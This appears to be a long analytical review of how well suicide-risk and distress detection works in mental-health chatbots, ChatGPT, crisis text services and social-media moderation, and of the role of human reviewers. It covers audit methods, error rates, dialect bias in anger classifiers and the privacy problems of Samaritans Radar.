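The psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800 conversations, so at most 536 involved a real risk. This raises the failure rate to about 0.6%, or 0.9% for September alone, which is still low. The paper's other figure, no missed suicide risk in 20,000 conversations, is weaker evidence than it seems because most of those conversations contained no known risk. By the same measure, an app that never offered anyone a helpline would have failed in fewer than 3% of them.

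The classifier alone did worse than the whole system. It missed 80 of the 536 conversations (15%), and the true share is higher if some of the 456 it caught were false alarms. A second, independent layer clearly helped. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and levels of urgency. When the user later wrote only in that code, the classifier found nothing, but the conversational model recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources.

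Nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not send forward. The judge is also a language model and may miss the same hints as Ash. Its instructions list giving away possessions as a sign of suicide risk but tell it not to flag isolated ambiguous statements, so it might or might not have flagged the message about the dog. They also tell it not to flag self-harm urges that a user is actively resisting. When a user promises not to act, the judge is told to treat this as strongly reassuring, although some people in danger make such promises.

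Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate is a lower bound. They could have narrowed the uncertainty by having the psychologists read a random sample of the other conversations. If a sample of 300 had contained no missed cases, the rule of three would have put an upper limit of about 190 on missed cases among the 19,200. With no missed cases in a sample of 3,000, the limit would have been about 19.

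The stricter rule for December saved psychologists a lot of reading, since they confirmed a risk in 51% of the conversations they read from that month, compared with 16% of those from September. But it adds to the problem by leaving out conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, which are probably the ambiguous ones. The fall from three failures to none is therefore no evidence that Ash improved.

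The audit did not count false alarms either. The paper argues that they do much less harm with AI than in clinical care, where a mistake can put someone in hospital. The judge's instructions, however, call false alarms "deeply harmful" because they distress users and damage trust. A developer cannot weigh that harm against the cases caught without knowing how many people saw a banner they did not need.

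Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and people who let researchers read their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Neither point shows the result is wrong. The paper also prints the judge's instructions and describes each failure, which lets outsiders find weaknesses like these.

### Fixed tests and continuous audits

The same paper reports results on four published tests for Ash's conversational model, run without the classifier, and for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. One test used ten requests about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each repeated 100 times. An automated judge rated 0.4% of Ash's replies as harmful, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the user then claimed, in a single sentence, to need the material for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10% and GPT-5's to 13%, which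 removed most of Ash's lead over GPT-5.

Another test measured how often models directly answered 30 questions about suicide. Ash did so 11% of the time and the GPT models 54% to 68%. In the paper's summary, these figures appear as rates of "enabling or harmful content", but a direct answer is often the right one. About four fifths of Ash's direct answers were to three questions on how to help oneself or a friend with suicidal thoughts. Ash answered only 5% of the questions clinicians considered least risky, such as requests for national statistics, while the GPT models answered all of them. On the most dangerous questions, Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never gave a direct answer. The result mostly shows that Ash is less likely to discuss suicide, which is not always safer.

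The other two tests were too easy to reveal differences between the models, since every model gave safe replies about 99% of the time or more.

Stamatis and colleagues stress that Ash's failure rates were far higher on the tests than in real use, but the tests and the audit measured different kinds of failure. The tests measured how often Ash answered questions or gave harmful content, while the audit measured how often people at risk received no crisis resources. A conversation in which Ash gave both a helpline number and harmful advice would have passed the audit. The tests also left out the classifier, so they could not have predicted how the full system would perform.

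This weakens the case for the paper's proposal that continuous auditing should replace certification on a limited set of tests. The body of the paper more cautiously recommends using both, which the evidence supports better. Developers can run a fixed test before anyone uses the product, and outsiders can repeat it and compare products. An audit can find things like the private code, and it can detect a decline after an update if the method stays the same. But it finds failures only after they have affected someone, and a company that audits itself chooses the judge, the sample and the rule for review.

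### Crisis messages with staff on hand

Fixed tests can also make a good system look useless. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Cerebral, an American online mental health provider, used to find crisis messages among the messages patients sent to their care teams. On 481 past messages, about a third of them crises, its specificity was only 12%. In real use during October 2022, it screened 102,471 messages, and its daily specificity was between 99.4% and 99.9%. The test was harder because many of its non-crisis messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, whereas most messages in real use were about matters such as appointments and medication.

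The software first kept only messages that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases typical of a crisis. A simple statistical model then scored those messages, and crisis specialists saw every one it flagged. About 0.5% of all messages were true crises, which covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone. Of the flagged messages, 66% were true crises. This works out to about 25 flags a day among 3,300 messages, few enough for staff to read them all.

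The paper's headline specificity of 97.0% applies only to messages that passed the word filter. If specificity across all messages had been 97.0%, precision would have been about 15%, and staff would have had to read more than 100 messages a day.

To choose a threshold, Cerebral asked six people, including clinicians, managers and data scientists, how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussion, the group settled on 20. By the rule *H*/(*H* + *B*), this means acting when the probability of a crisis is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. In practice, the system used a lower threshold of 1%.

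Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5% and analyse 17 missed crises. Four of these never reached the model because the word filter lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". Elsewhere, they count 28 crisis messages that the filter discarded. If that number is right, sensitivity was nearer 93%. The team's method for finding missed crises was stronger than the Ash audit's, because Cerebral's staff still handled every message and had to pass any crisis on to the specialists. However, if the staff did not recognise a hint of crisis in a message, it would still have been counted as harmless.

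With the system in use, crisis specialists saw urgent messages within a median of 8 to 13 minutes. Before that, responses to messages took over nine hours on average. A few very long waits can inflate an average, but probably not enough to explain the whole improvement. Most of the remaining delay occurred because the software checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists usually dealt with a flag within about a minute after it appeared. The study did not measure whether patients fared better.

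Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers counsel people by text message, uses software to decide who should be answered first. *Detecting Crisis*, the organisation's description of the system around the end of 2017, reports that the model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk and that 94% of high-risk texters could reach a counsellor in under five minutes. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. A quarter of them had previously waited more than 35 minutes, and that threshold fell to 11 minutes.

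False alarms do little harm in a queue because they only make other people wait slightly longer. Missed cases matter more because, although everyone eventually reaches a counsellor, a person whom the model underrates may wait longer than if the service had answered in order of arrival. On a busy night, this could affect many of the 14% whom the model did not identify. The organisation's account also does not report the model's precision, which matters because a model that marked every texter as high-risk would have a sensitivity of 100% without shortening anyone's wait.

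Deciding who needs the emergency services is much harder than deciding whom to answer first. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,309 chats about suicide from an Israeli crisis service. In 312 of them, volunteers and their supervisors had judged the danger imminent and contacted the police or child protection. A model based on the phrases people used found only 49% of these chats, and 47% of its flags were correct. A modern language model might do better.

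Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, used Crisis Text Line data for a similar task, predicting whether a conversation would lead to a request for the emergency services. Their model did almost as well with the first three quarters of the conversation as with all of it. The test was easier than real use because it compared these cases only with people who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe, leaving out everyone in between. Talk of the police was one of the strongest predictors, possibly because some counsellors had already raised the idea of calling them.

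### Detection and routing in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has far more users than any of these services, but very few of its conversations are about mental health. OpenAI has described its safeguards in detail but has published few figures on how well they work.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke its safety rules. The classifiers that should have blocked harmful replies also sometimes rated content as less serious than it was. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and in the company's tests they followed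 safety rules more consistently.

By October, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations and had tested a new model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91% of the new model's replies met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in ordinary use.

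This last figure is the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a fall of 65% could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If OpenAI looked for bad replies only in conversations its system had identified as sensitive, both the old and new rates would leave out conversations where the system missed the cue. Clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a score of 91% mainly shows how closely the model follows OpenAI's rules.

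OpenAI has since tried to detect risks that become clear only over time. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For example, someone might express despair on Monday and then ask an ordinary-sounding question on Thursday in a new chat that, on its own, shows no sign of risk.

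In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe replies rose by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the signs were spread over several chats. OpenAI again gives no starting rate, so the 50% rise could be from 40% safe replies to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. An error could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question as dangerous. However, users in OpenAI's tests of everyday chats did not prefer replies written without the summaries.

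### Looking for Trusted Contact

A chatbot may also recognise a crisis that nobody near the person knows about. The Trusted Contact feature can alert a friend or relative after human review, but only if the nominated person accepts within a week.

*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, examines how users learn about the feature, called Trusted Contact. The reporter, the editor and several other users they asked had never received a notice about it. A colleague then opened a new account on the phone app, which asked what voice the chatbot should have but did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT first replied that she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until she pressed further.

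OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work with voice, but that it was working on this. The company said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up the feature when someone types messages that show suicidal thoughts and serious distress. It reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's check covered too few people to estimate how many users know about the feature, but it shows that a new user could sign up without hearing of it.

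The share of users who have a contact in place limits how many people in danger the system can send an alert for. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier catches 90% of users in serious danger, reviewers confirm 90% of those cases, and 10% of these users have a contact in place. An alert then goes out for about 8% of the people in danger. Perfect detection would raise this to 9%, while doubling the number of users with a contact would raise it to about 16%. When few users have a contact, improving the sign-up screen so that more of them add one has more room to help than improving the classifier.

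The experts NPR consulted saw some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone who was very upset. People in her organisation's support groups had said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, said that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may not want to name a contact, because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

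### Two deaths

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she had spent months confiding in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how much danger she was in. Her family found the conversations months after her death and shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

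ChatGPT did recommend the 988 crisis line to her, so it recognised at least some of the danger. It is not known whether she called. No step brought in another person. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess suicide risk, and that chatbots do not make this connection. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, to encourage people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and to connect them with crisis services. The reply describes what ChatGPT should do in general and does not explain what happened in her case.

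Trusted Contact appeared 15 months after Laura Reiley's daughter died. It might not have helped her, because she would have had to nominate someone, and she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from the people closest to her. Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. That is possible, but her daughter might have told nobody even without ChatGPT. Her therapist did not know about the suicidal thoughts, which shows that a person in the chatbot's place would not always notice them.

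Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents have sued OpenAI. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and discouraged him from seeking his family's help, while OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm without any intervention. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports a further allegation that the company intentionally weakened its safeguards before his death.

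A California court has coordinated the mental health lawsuits against OpenAI into a single proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI responds to the lawsuits as a group and asks people to reserve judgement because, it says, the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant facts and circumstances. It also promises to make a genuine effort to understand what happened.

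If the allegation about the 377 messages is true, the software detected the risk and the failure came afterward, so more sensitive detection would not have helped. This would fit OpenAI's description of its procedures in August 2025, which included human review for threats against other people but relied on ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to help. However, the number does not show what the flags were for. Software may have recorded them for later analysis without alerting anyone, or staff may have seen them and done nothing, and these failures would need different remedies.

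A single case can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. By NPR's estimate, more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, and the public hears about very few of them. Those few are not typical, because a case is far more likely to reach a newspaper or a court when someone has died and the chat log survives, while people who call a helpline because a chatbot suggested it rarely make the news.

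A chat log cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death or that a better reply would have prevented it. It can help investigators locate the failure, but only if the developer also recorded the classifier's scores, the threshold in force at the time, what the user saw on screen and whether anyone reviewed the case. Without those records, investigators cannot tell whether the software missed a cue or flagged it and nobody acted.

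## Evidence from social media moderation

Social platforms can use inferred emotion to look for abuse, offer help, and limit the spread of posts about self-harm. A chatbot's mistake mainly affects the person using it, but a post also has readers, so a moderation mistake can hide the post from people who would have helped or leave someone exposed to abuse.

### How platforms can use inferred emotion

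Abuse detection can use anger or disgust as one signal among several. A classifier might combine an anger score with the words of the post, earlier reports about the account, and whether the post addresses another user. The score is useful because a lot of abuse is angry, but it cannot show on its own that a post breaks a rule, since people can be angry without abusing anyone. It can also miss abuse that doesn't sound angry.

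Offers of help usually depend on signs of distress rather than on a named emotion. When someone searches Instagram for terms about suicide or self-harm, the app shows no results and points to sources of help, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). It also offers help after searches about mental health in general. The San Antonio Observer reported that parents get an alert only after repeated searches because Meta thinks too many unnecessary alerts would make them less useful. In October, Bell reported that the alerts also cover Facebook, in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

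Meta accepts more false alarms when a teenager talks to its chatbot, Meta AI. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), staff read every chat the software flags before alerting a parent, but they send the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. A chat contains more evidence than a search term, and a person has read it, so a lower threshold for alerts is defensible. But a false alarm may do more harm, for example if the teenager was writing about problems with that parent.

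Meta allows people to post about their own suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it uses software to try to avoid recommending those posts. Limiting a post's reach is meant to protect readers, but the writer may not notice that fewer people see it.

### How the errors differ from those of a support tool

The posts below are invented.

| Post | Possible misreading | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "A year of mould and my landlord does nothing. I'm so angry I could scream." | Abuse | The platform hides a complaint |
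| "Two years today since I last hurt myself. I never thought I'd get here." | Current self-harm | Fewer people see a post about recovery |
| "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote. No hard feelings!" | Harmless, because it is calm | The abuse stays up |
| "This group project will be the death of me." | A crisis | The writer gets a helpline number or, at worst, a visit from the police |

If a support tool misread the first two messages, it would give an unsuitable reply and the user could correct it. The writer of a post may not get that chance, because someone who does not know that the platform has stopped recommending their post will not appeal. The company may therefore never learn of its mistake.

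Hiding a post can also cut the writer off from help. Daniel Reidenberg, who runs the suicide prevention charity Save.org, argues on Meta's website that removing a post about someone's pain loses a chance to save that person's life. But some readers may be struggling with self-harm and be better off not seeing the post. A platform setting a threshold for limiting posts has to consider both writers and readers, whereas the threshold for a helpline banner mostly concerns one person.

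The third post poses a different problem because the writer may well be calm, so the software could be right about the emotion. Better emotion recognition would not help the platform find this post, and if its abuse classifier relied heavily on anger, a correct emotion label would make the post more likely to stay up.

### Emotion labels on tweets about suicide

A platform might use the emotion in a post to tell a joke from a crisis. *All Models are Wrong, But Some are Deadly* (Schoene, Ramachandranpillai et al., 2024) compared human emotion labels with those of three small classifiers on 3,977 tweets from a dataset about suicide. Of these tweets, 443 expressed the writer's own suicidal thoughts and 165 were jokes. Most of the rest were irrelevant, and some were news stories or general discussion.

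The classifiers agreed with the human labels less often than chance would predict, with kappas between −0.05 and −0.13. One person wrote of wanting to die more than anything. The human label was sadness, but two classifiers labelled it surprise and the third labelled it joy. People had labelled a joke as joy, but the classifiers labelled it surprise, sadness and anger.

The comparison was partly unfair because two of the classifiers had no "neutral" option, so they could not correctly label the 1,576 tweets (40%) that humans had labelled "neutral". The third had the option but used it only 207 times, and it labelled 1,547 tweets "surprise", compared with 226 in the human labels. The published label counts for the other two classifiers do not add up to 3,977, which is another reason not to rely on the exact kappas. All three classifiers were also much smaller than today's language models,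 so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The human labels are more informative for a platform today. Annotators most often labelled posts expressing the writer's own suicidal thoughts as neutral, angry or sad. If a platform offered help only when a post seemed sad, it would miss many people who had said they were suicidal, even if its software matched the human labels perfectly. Emotion labels might be more useful for ruling out jokes, which annotators mostly labelled as neutral or joyful. But someone in danger can also sound relieved or cheerful, as in the message about the dog.

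### False anger in African American English

Errors in recognising anger affect some writers more than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) examined tweets in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habits ("I be out every Friday"). People outside a community can easily misread its language. For instance, "You're a fool" may be friendly banter between African American speakers but sound like an insult to a white reader.

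The researchers began with 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. Software scored each tweet by how many features of the dialect it contained. Twelve annotators then labelled the emotions in a sample of 875 tweets, about half of which had a high dialect score. For the high-scoring tweets, the reference labels came only from the three annotators who were African American and spoke the dialect.

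SpanEmo, a classifier popular with social scientists, wrongly found anger in 25% of tweets with little or no dialect and 60% of those with a lot. If a platform sent every post labeled angry to its moderators, 1,000 posts without anger from each group would produce 250 false alarms in the first group and 600 in the second. GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes overall, but its false alarm rate for anger was 2.8 times as high on the dialect tweets. Its average rate was 12%, which implies roughly 20% on the dialect tweets and 7% on the rest. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect tweets.

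GPT-4o-mini's problem with dialect tweets appears only when the results are separated by emotion and by type of error, so a developer could easily overlook it. Averaged over all emotions, the model's scores on the dialect tweets were close to its scores on the whole sample, with precision of 0.57 compared with 0.55 and sensitivity of 0.69 compared with 0.70.

Swear words and the n-word probably explain part of the gap. Speakers of the dialect often use such words for emphasis or among friends, but the words influenced the models' anger and disgust labels more than the dialect speakers' labels. Annotators who did not speak the dialect had a similar bias, and the models' labels for anger, disgust and joy were mostly closer to theirs than to the dialect speakers' labels. A moderator from outside the community might therefore confirm the software's mistakes.

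The exact rates are uncertain. Dorn and colleagues used a very low threshold for SpanEmo, counting an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05. A platform that required a higher score would get fewer false alarms in both groups, though the ratio between them might not improve. The threshold cannot explain the gap for GPT-4o-mini, which named the emotions directly. The reference labels for the dialect tweets are also less reliable, because only one or two people labelled each tweet, compared with an average of 3.4 for the others. But the dialect speakers generally saw more anger than the other annotators, which should have reduced false alarms.

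Across Los Angeles, the models also tended to detect more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (median correlation 0.27). Most of those tweets were unlabelled, so this does not prove that the models were wrong. But if a company or city used such software to map public mood, errors on single tweets could make whole neighbourhoods look angry.

Training on more varied text helped only slightly. Latimer, a GPT-based model fine-tuned on material such as oral histories and community publications, had a false alarm rate for anger that was 2.6 times as high on the dialect tweets as on the other tweets. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 2.8.

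### Coded insults and calm threats

*A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance* (Green, Shea and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o could identify seven tactics in hostile comments, such as threatening violence, insulting another user, attacking what that user had written, or telling them to leave. The test used 560 comments from YouTube and Twitter in which people objected to something another user had written. Moderators have to make similar distinctions when they decide whether an angry comment is abusive, although these tactics are not emotions.

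GPT-4 did best on physical threats, with an F1 score of up to 0.83, although there were only 17 of them. It did much worse on attacks on what someone had written. When prompted to look for that tactic alone, GPT-4 found 74% of the true cases, but only 17% of the comments it flagged were correct. It must have flagged about 370 of the 560 comments, when there were only 87 true cases. People had agreed well on this tactic, so a vague category alone does not explain the difficulty.

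Some of the mistakes involved insults that contained no hostile words. "Let's go Brandon" is a coded obscenity about Joe Biden, but GPT-4 interpreted it as a cheer for someone called Brandon. It also missed insults made with clown and sheep emojis. In another comment, someone mentioned a prediction that the country would need regular revolution and added "I'm ready." The human label was a physical threat. GPT-4 noted the writer's readiness for drastic action but identified no threat to a particular person or group. That interpretation is reasonable, and a platform's written rules would have to specify whether such comments count as threats.

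Small changes to the prompt had large effects. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.91 for physical threats when it had to choose from a list of tactics, but it correctly identified none when asked a yes-or-no question. Developers therefore have to retest a system after rewording its prompt, even if the model is the same.

*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) found that language models can also do better than people at labelling political messages on social media. Good performance on one labelling task is weak evidence of good performance on another. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would very probably recognise "Let's go Brandon". But people keep inventing coded insults, sometimes to get past moderators, and a model may not know one that appeared after its training. A test of comments from 2021 cannot measure how quickly a platform will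 learn to recognise new insults.

### Three moderation filters and 258 counselling transcripts

Companies also use moderation software to check the messages chatbots receive and send. Strict filters could stop users from discussing painful subjects, while lax ones could let harmful advice through. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested three such filters on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions between people. An earlier research team had rated 154 of the sessions as high quality and 104 as low quality. In the low-quality sessions, the counsellor mostly gave orders or potentially harmful advice.

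The filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Mistral model to recognise harmful replies by a counsellor. The table shows how well each system detected such replies. The specificities can be calculated from the other two columns.

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
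| ShieldGemma | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

All three filters did barely better than guessing on this task, with balanced accuracies just above 0.50. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing. Llama Guard flagged about a third of the harmful cases, but also about a third of the harmless ones.

About 90% of Llama Guard's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which covers medical, legal and financial advice. This category makes sense for a general chatbot that should not pose as a doctor, but counsellors give advice as part of their work, so the filter flagged ordinary counselling. A developer who saw only the overall flag rate of 28% might think Llama Guard was more sensitive to danger than the other two, when it was mostly applying a broad rule to the wrong kind of conversation.

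The test did not fairly measure how well the filters do their own jobs. OpenAI's service looks for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A counsellor who ignores a client's feelings or pushes them into a decision can do harm without any of these. The paper is also unclear about what counted as a correct answer. Two of its authors labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's categories, but the results table reports how well the filters detected "toxic" replies by therapists. A filter could do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

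The labels and the size of the test make these results less certain. Both authors labelled the first 25 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.64, then divided the rest between them. The published scores are consistent with 35 harmful cases and 120 harmless ones. If so, Llama Guard caught 12 of the 35 harmful cases, and its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 21% to 51%. The Mistral model's training was closer to the task, but it missed almost half of the harmful cases and flagged 35% of the harmless ones. Either bad counselling is hard to recognise, or the labels were inconsistent, or both.

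The results are still a reason for caution if a developer plans to use one of these filters, unchanged, as the safeguard in a support tool. The developer also cannot simply give the filter new instructions, because when Kim and colleagues tried to make the systems apply each other's categories, they got no meaningful or reliable results. OpenAI's service returns a score for each category, so a developer could lower the threshold for self-harm, but the service would still not detect bad advice.

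The researchers were originally worried that filters would interrupt counselling conversations. The low flag rates for OpenAI's service (2%) and ShieldGemma (1%) also suggest that these two rarely would, but the paper does not report how many of the transcripts discussed suicide or self-harm. In one flagged conversation, a client described being angry with a supervisor and pushing a sister out of the way. Clients need to be able to talk about such things, as do people venting to friends online.

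### Facebook's suicide-risk detection

Facebook's system for finding suicidal posts shows how moderation software can work with human reviewers, and how little outsiders may learn about the software's accuracy. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that early versions flagged too many harmless posts to be of much use to the reviewers. The engineers had few suicidal posts to train the classifier on and a vast number of ordinary ones, most of which were so unlike suicidal posts that they added little to its training.

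The solution was to train the classifier on confirmed cases and on posts that users had reported as suicidal but reviewers had judged not to show a risk. Many of the rejected posts were jokes like the one about homework, so the classifier could learn to distinguish crises from jokes instead of from holiday photos. Other developers can use the same method if they keep a record of the reports their reviewers reject.

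The method depends on someone having reported the post. Facebook acknowledged that many posts expressing suicidal thoughts are never reported, and that its classifier did not find all of them. If nobody notices a hint, the post will be in neither the confirmed nor the rejected cases. Facebook also described reports and comments from friends and family as the strongest signal of risk. The system may therefore work less well for people whose posts get no comments, some of whom may be especially isolated.

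In serious cases, the staff who review flagged posts contact the emergency services. Facebook has published several figures on how often this happens:

- Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported over 100 welfare checks by first responders in one month, based on what its software had found.
- By September 2018, the total was over 1,000, according to Card.
- In November 2018, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, gave a figure of 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018).
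- In 2025, Meta made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide.

The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because it seems to include posts that users reported as well as those that software found. None of the figures measures the system's accuracy. The 19,000 referrals in 2025 could include 3,800 false alarms, if 80% of the people referred were in immediate danger, or 11,400, if only 40% were. The figures also don't measure how many people in danger the system missed.

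*Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (World Economic Forum, 2017) reports a Facebook product manager's claim that the software was more accurate than reports from users, but gives no number. By late 2018, the company had still refused to publish an accuracy rate. Davis argued that revealing too much about how the system worked could let people "play games" with it. This is a good reason to keep the list of warning signs secret, but publishing the share of false alarms would not help anyone fool the software. EU law now requires platforms to publish error rates for automated moderation, though Facebook had not introduced the suicide-risk system in Europe when Davis spoke.

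Some police officials and mental health experts said in a New York Times report, archived by News Sniffer, that Facebook had helped officers find and stop people who were clearly about to harm themselves. The law review article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) lists possible harms, including needless confinement in hospital, violent encounters with the police and a higher risk of suicide. These sources describe what can happen after a referral, but not how often it happens. To find out, Meta would need to learn from the emergency services what they found at each visit and what happened to the person afterwards.

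Human review makes a false alarm less likely to reach the police, but reviewers may also be wrong, since they see a post and its comments and cannot examine the person. Staff may also prefer calling the police to ignoring a warning, because they are easier to blame for a death after an ignored warning than for a needless visit.

Barnett and Torous proposed reducing errors by training a separate model for each user. Such a model might learn that one person often makes dark jokes, while the same words from someone else would be a sudden change. The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) objects that this would be too invasive and probably ineffective. Facebook would have to keep and update a suicide-risk model of every user. Barnett and Torous also acknowledge that the approach would work only for people who had already posted enough to train the model,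 so it could not help new users.

Mason Marks, a doctor and legal researcher, also warned in the MPR News report that people who fear a visit from the police may stop writing openly about suicide. If they did, the system would have fewer warnings to detect, and its records might make it look as if fewer people were at risk.

### Samaritans Radar

The British charity Samaritans ran into a similar problem with Radar, a much simpler system launched on 29 October 2014. Radar searched tweets for words and phrases that might show someone was struggling to cope. Anyone could sign up to monitor the accounts they followed. When Radar found a worrying tweet, it emailed them a link to advice on offering support. Samaritans wanted to give people a second chance to see a friend's tweet they might have missed.

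Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data. Radar had monitored people without their consent and without notifying them. According to Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help*, Samaritans suggested that people could make their tweets private or join a list of excluded accounts. But people had to know about Radar to do either, and making their tweets private meant no longer taking part in public conversation.

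Critics also complained about Radar's high error rate, and BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported that some people mocked its false alarms. A petition pointed out that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find out when their targets were especially vulnerable. More accurate software would have raised fewer false alarms, but its alerts would also have been more useful to stalkers and bullies, so a developer could not have made Radar safe just by improving its sensitivity and precision.

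Radar raised a privacy question even though the tweets were already public. Its email alerts singled out a tweet that only a few friends might otherwise have seen, and also revealed an inference that the writer might not be coping. Unlike users of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, the people Radar monitored did not choose who received the alerts.

### Whether users accept it

The reaction to Radar is evidence that some people, including members of the mental health community on Twitter, strongly object to having their emotions inferred from their posts. Some feared that users would censor themselves and that those who were struggling would lose a place to find support. The reaction does not show how most Twitter users felt, because people who were upset had more reason to speak up, by complaining or signing a petition, than those who found Radar reassuring or had never heard of it.

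Continued use of Facebook is not good evidence of acceptance either. Many users may not know that software screens their posts for suicide risk, and leaving the platform could mean losing touch with friends. A survey of a representative sample would be much better evidence, but only if its questions describe what happens after the software infers risk. Someone might welcome a helpline banner that nobody else sees, reluctantly accept a check by trained staff, and refuse any system that could alert a follower or the police. A single question about whether "emotion recognition" is acceptable would not distinguish between these responses. The survey would also need to include enough people who have had suicidal thoughts, since they are the most likely to change what they write.

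## Studies of expert review

Companies that use software to detect distress often promise that a trained person will check its output. How much this protects users depends on which messages the person sees and what the software has already suggested about those messages.

### Four ways to use experts

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write the reference labels before launch | Mistakes that show up in the test set | Mistakes on messages unlike those in the test, and any that the experts share |
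| Experts approve each output before it takes effect | False alarms and bad replies | Missed cues, if the experts see only flags, and errors they fail to notice |
| Experts check only uncertain cases | Errors made with low confidence | Errors made with high confidence |
| Experts audit samples afterwards | Errors of every kind, if the sample includes unflagged messages | Errors too rare to appear in the sample, and harm that has already happened |

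Many products combine these arrangements. A team might write labels for a test, approve every alert to a relative, and audit old conversations monthly. Approving every output is practical only when there are few of them, as with alerts to a chosen contact. No company could have a clinician read every reply from a popular chatbot before the user sees it.

Reviewers who read only flagged messages can measure precision but not sensitivity, because they never see the cues the system missed. They might confirm 90% of the flags without knowing whether the system catches most people in danger or hardly any. To find out, reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged messages.

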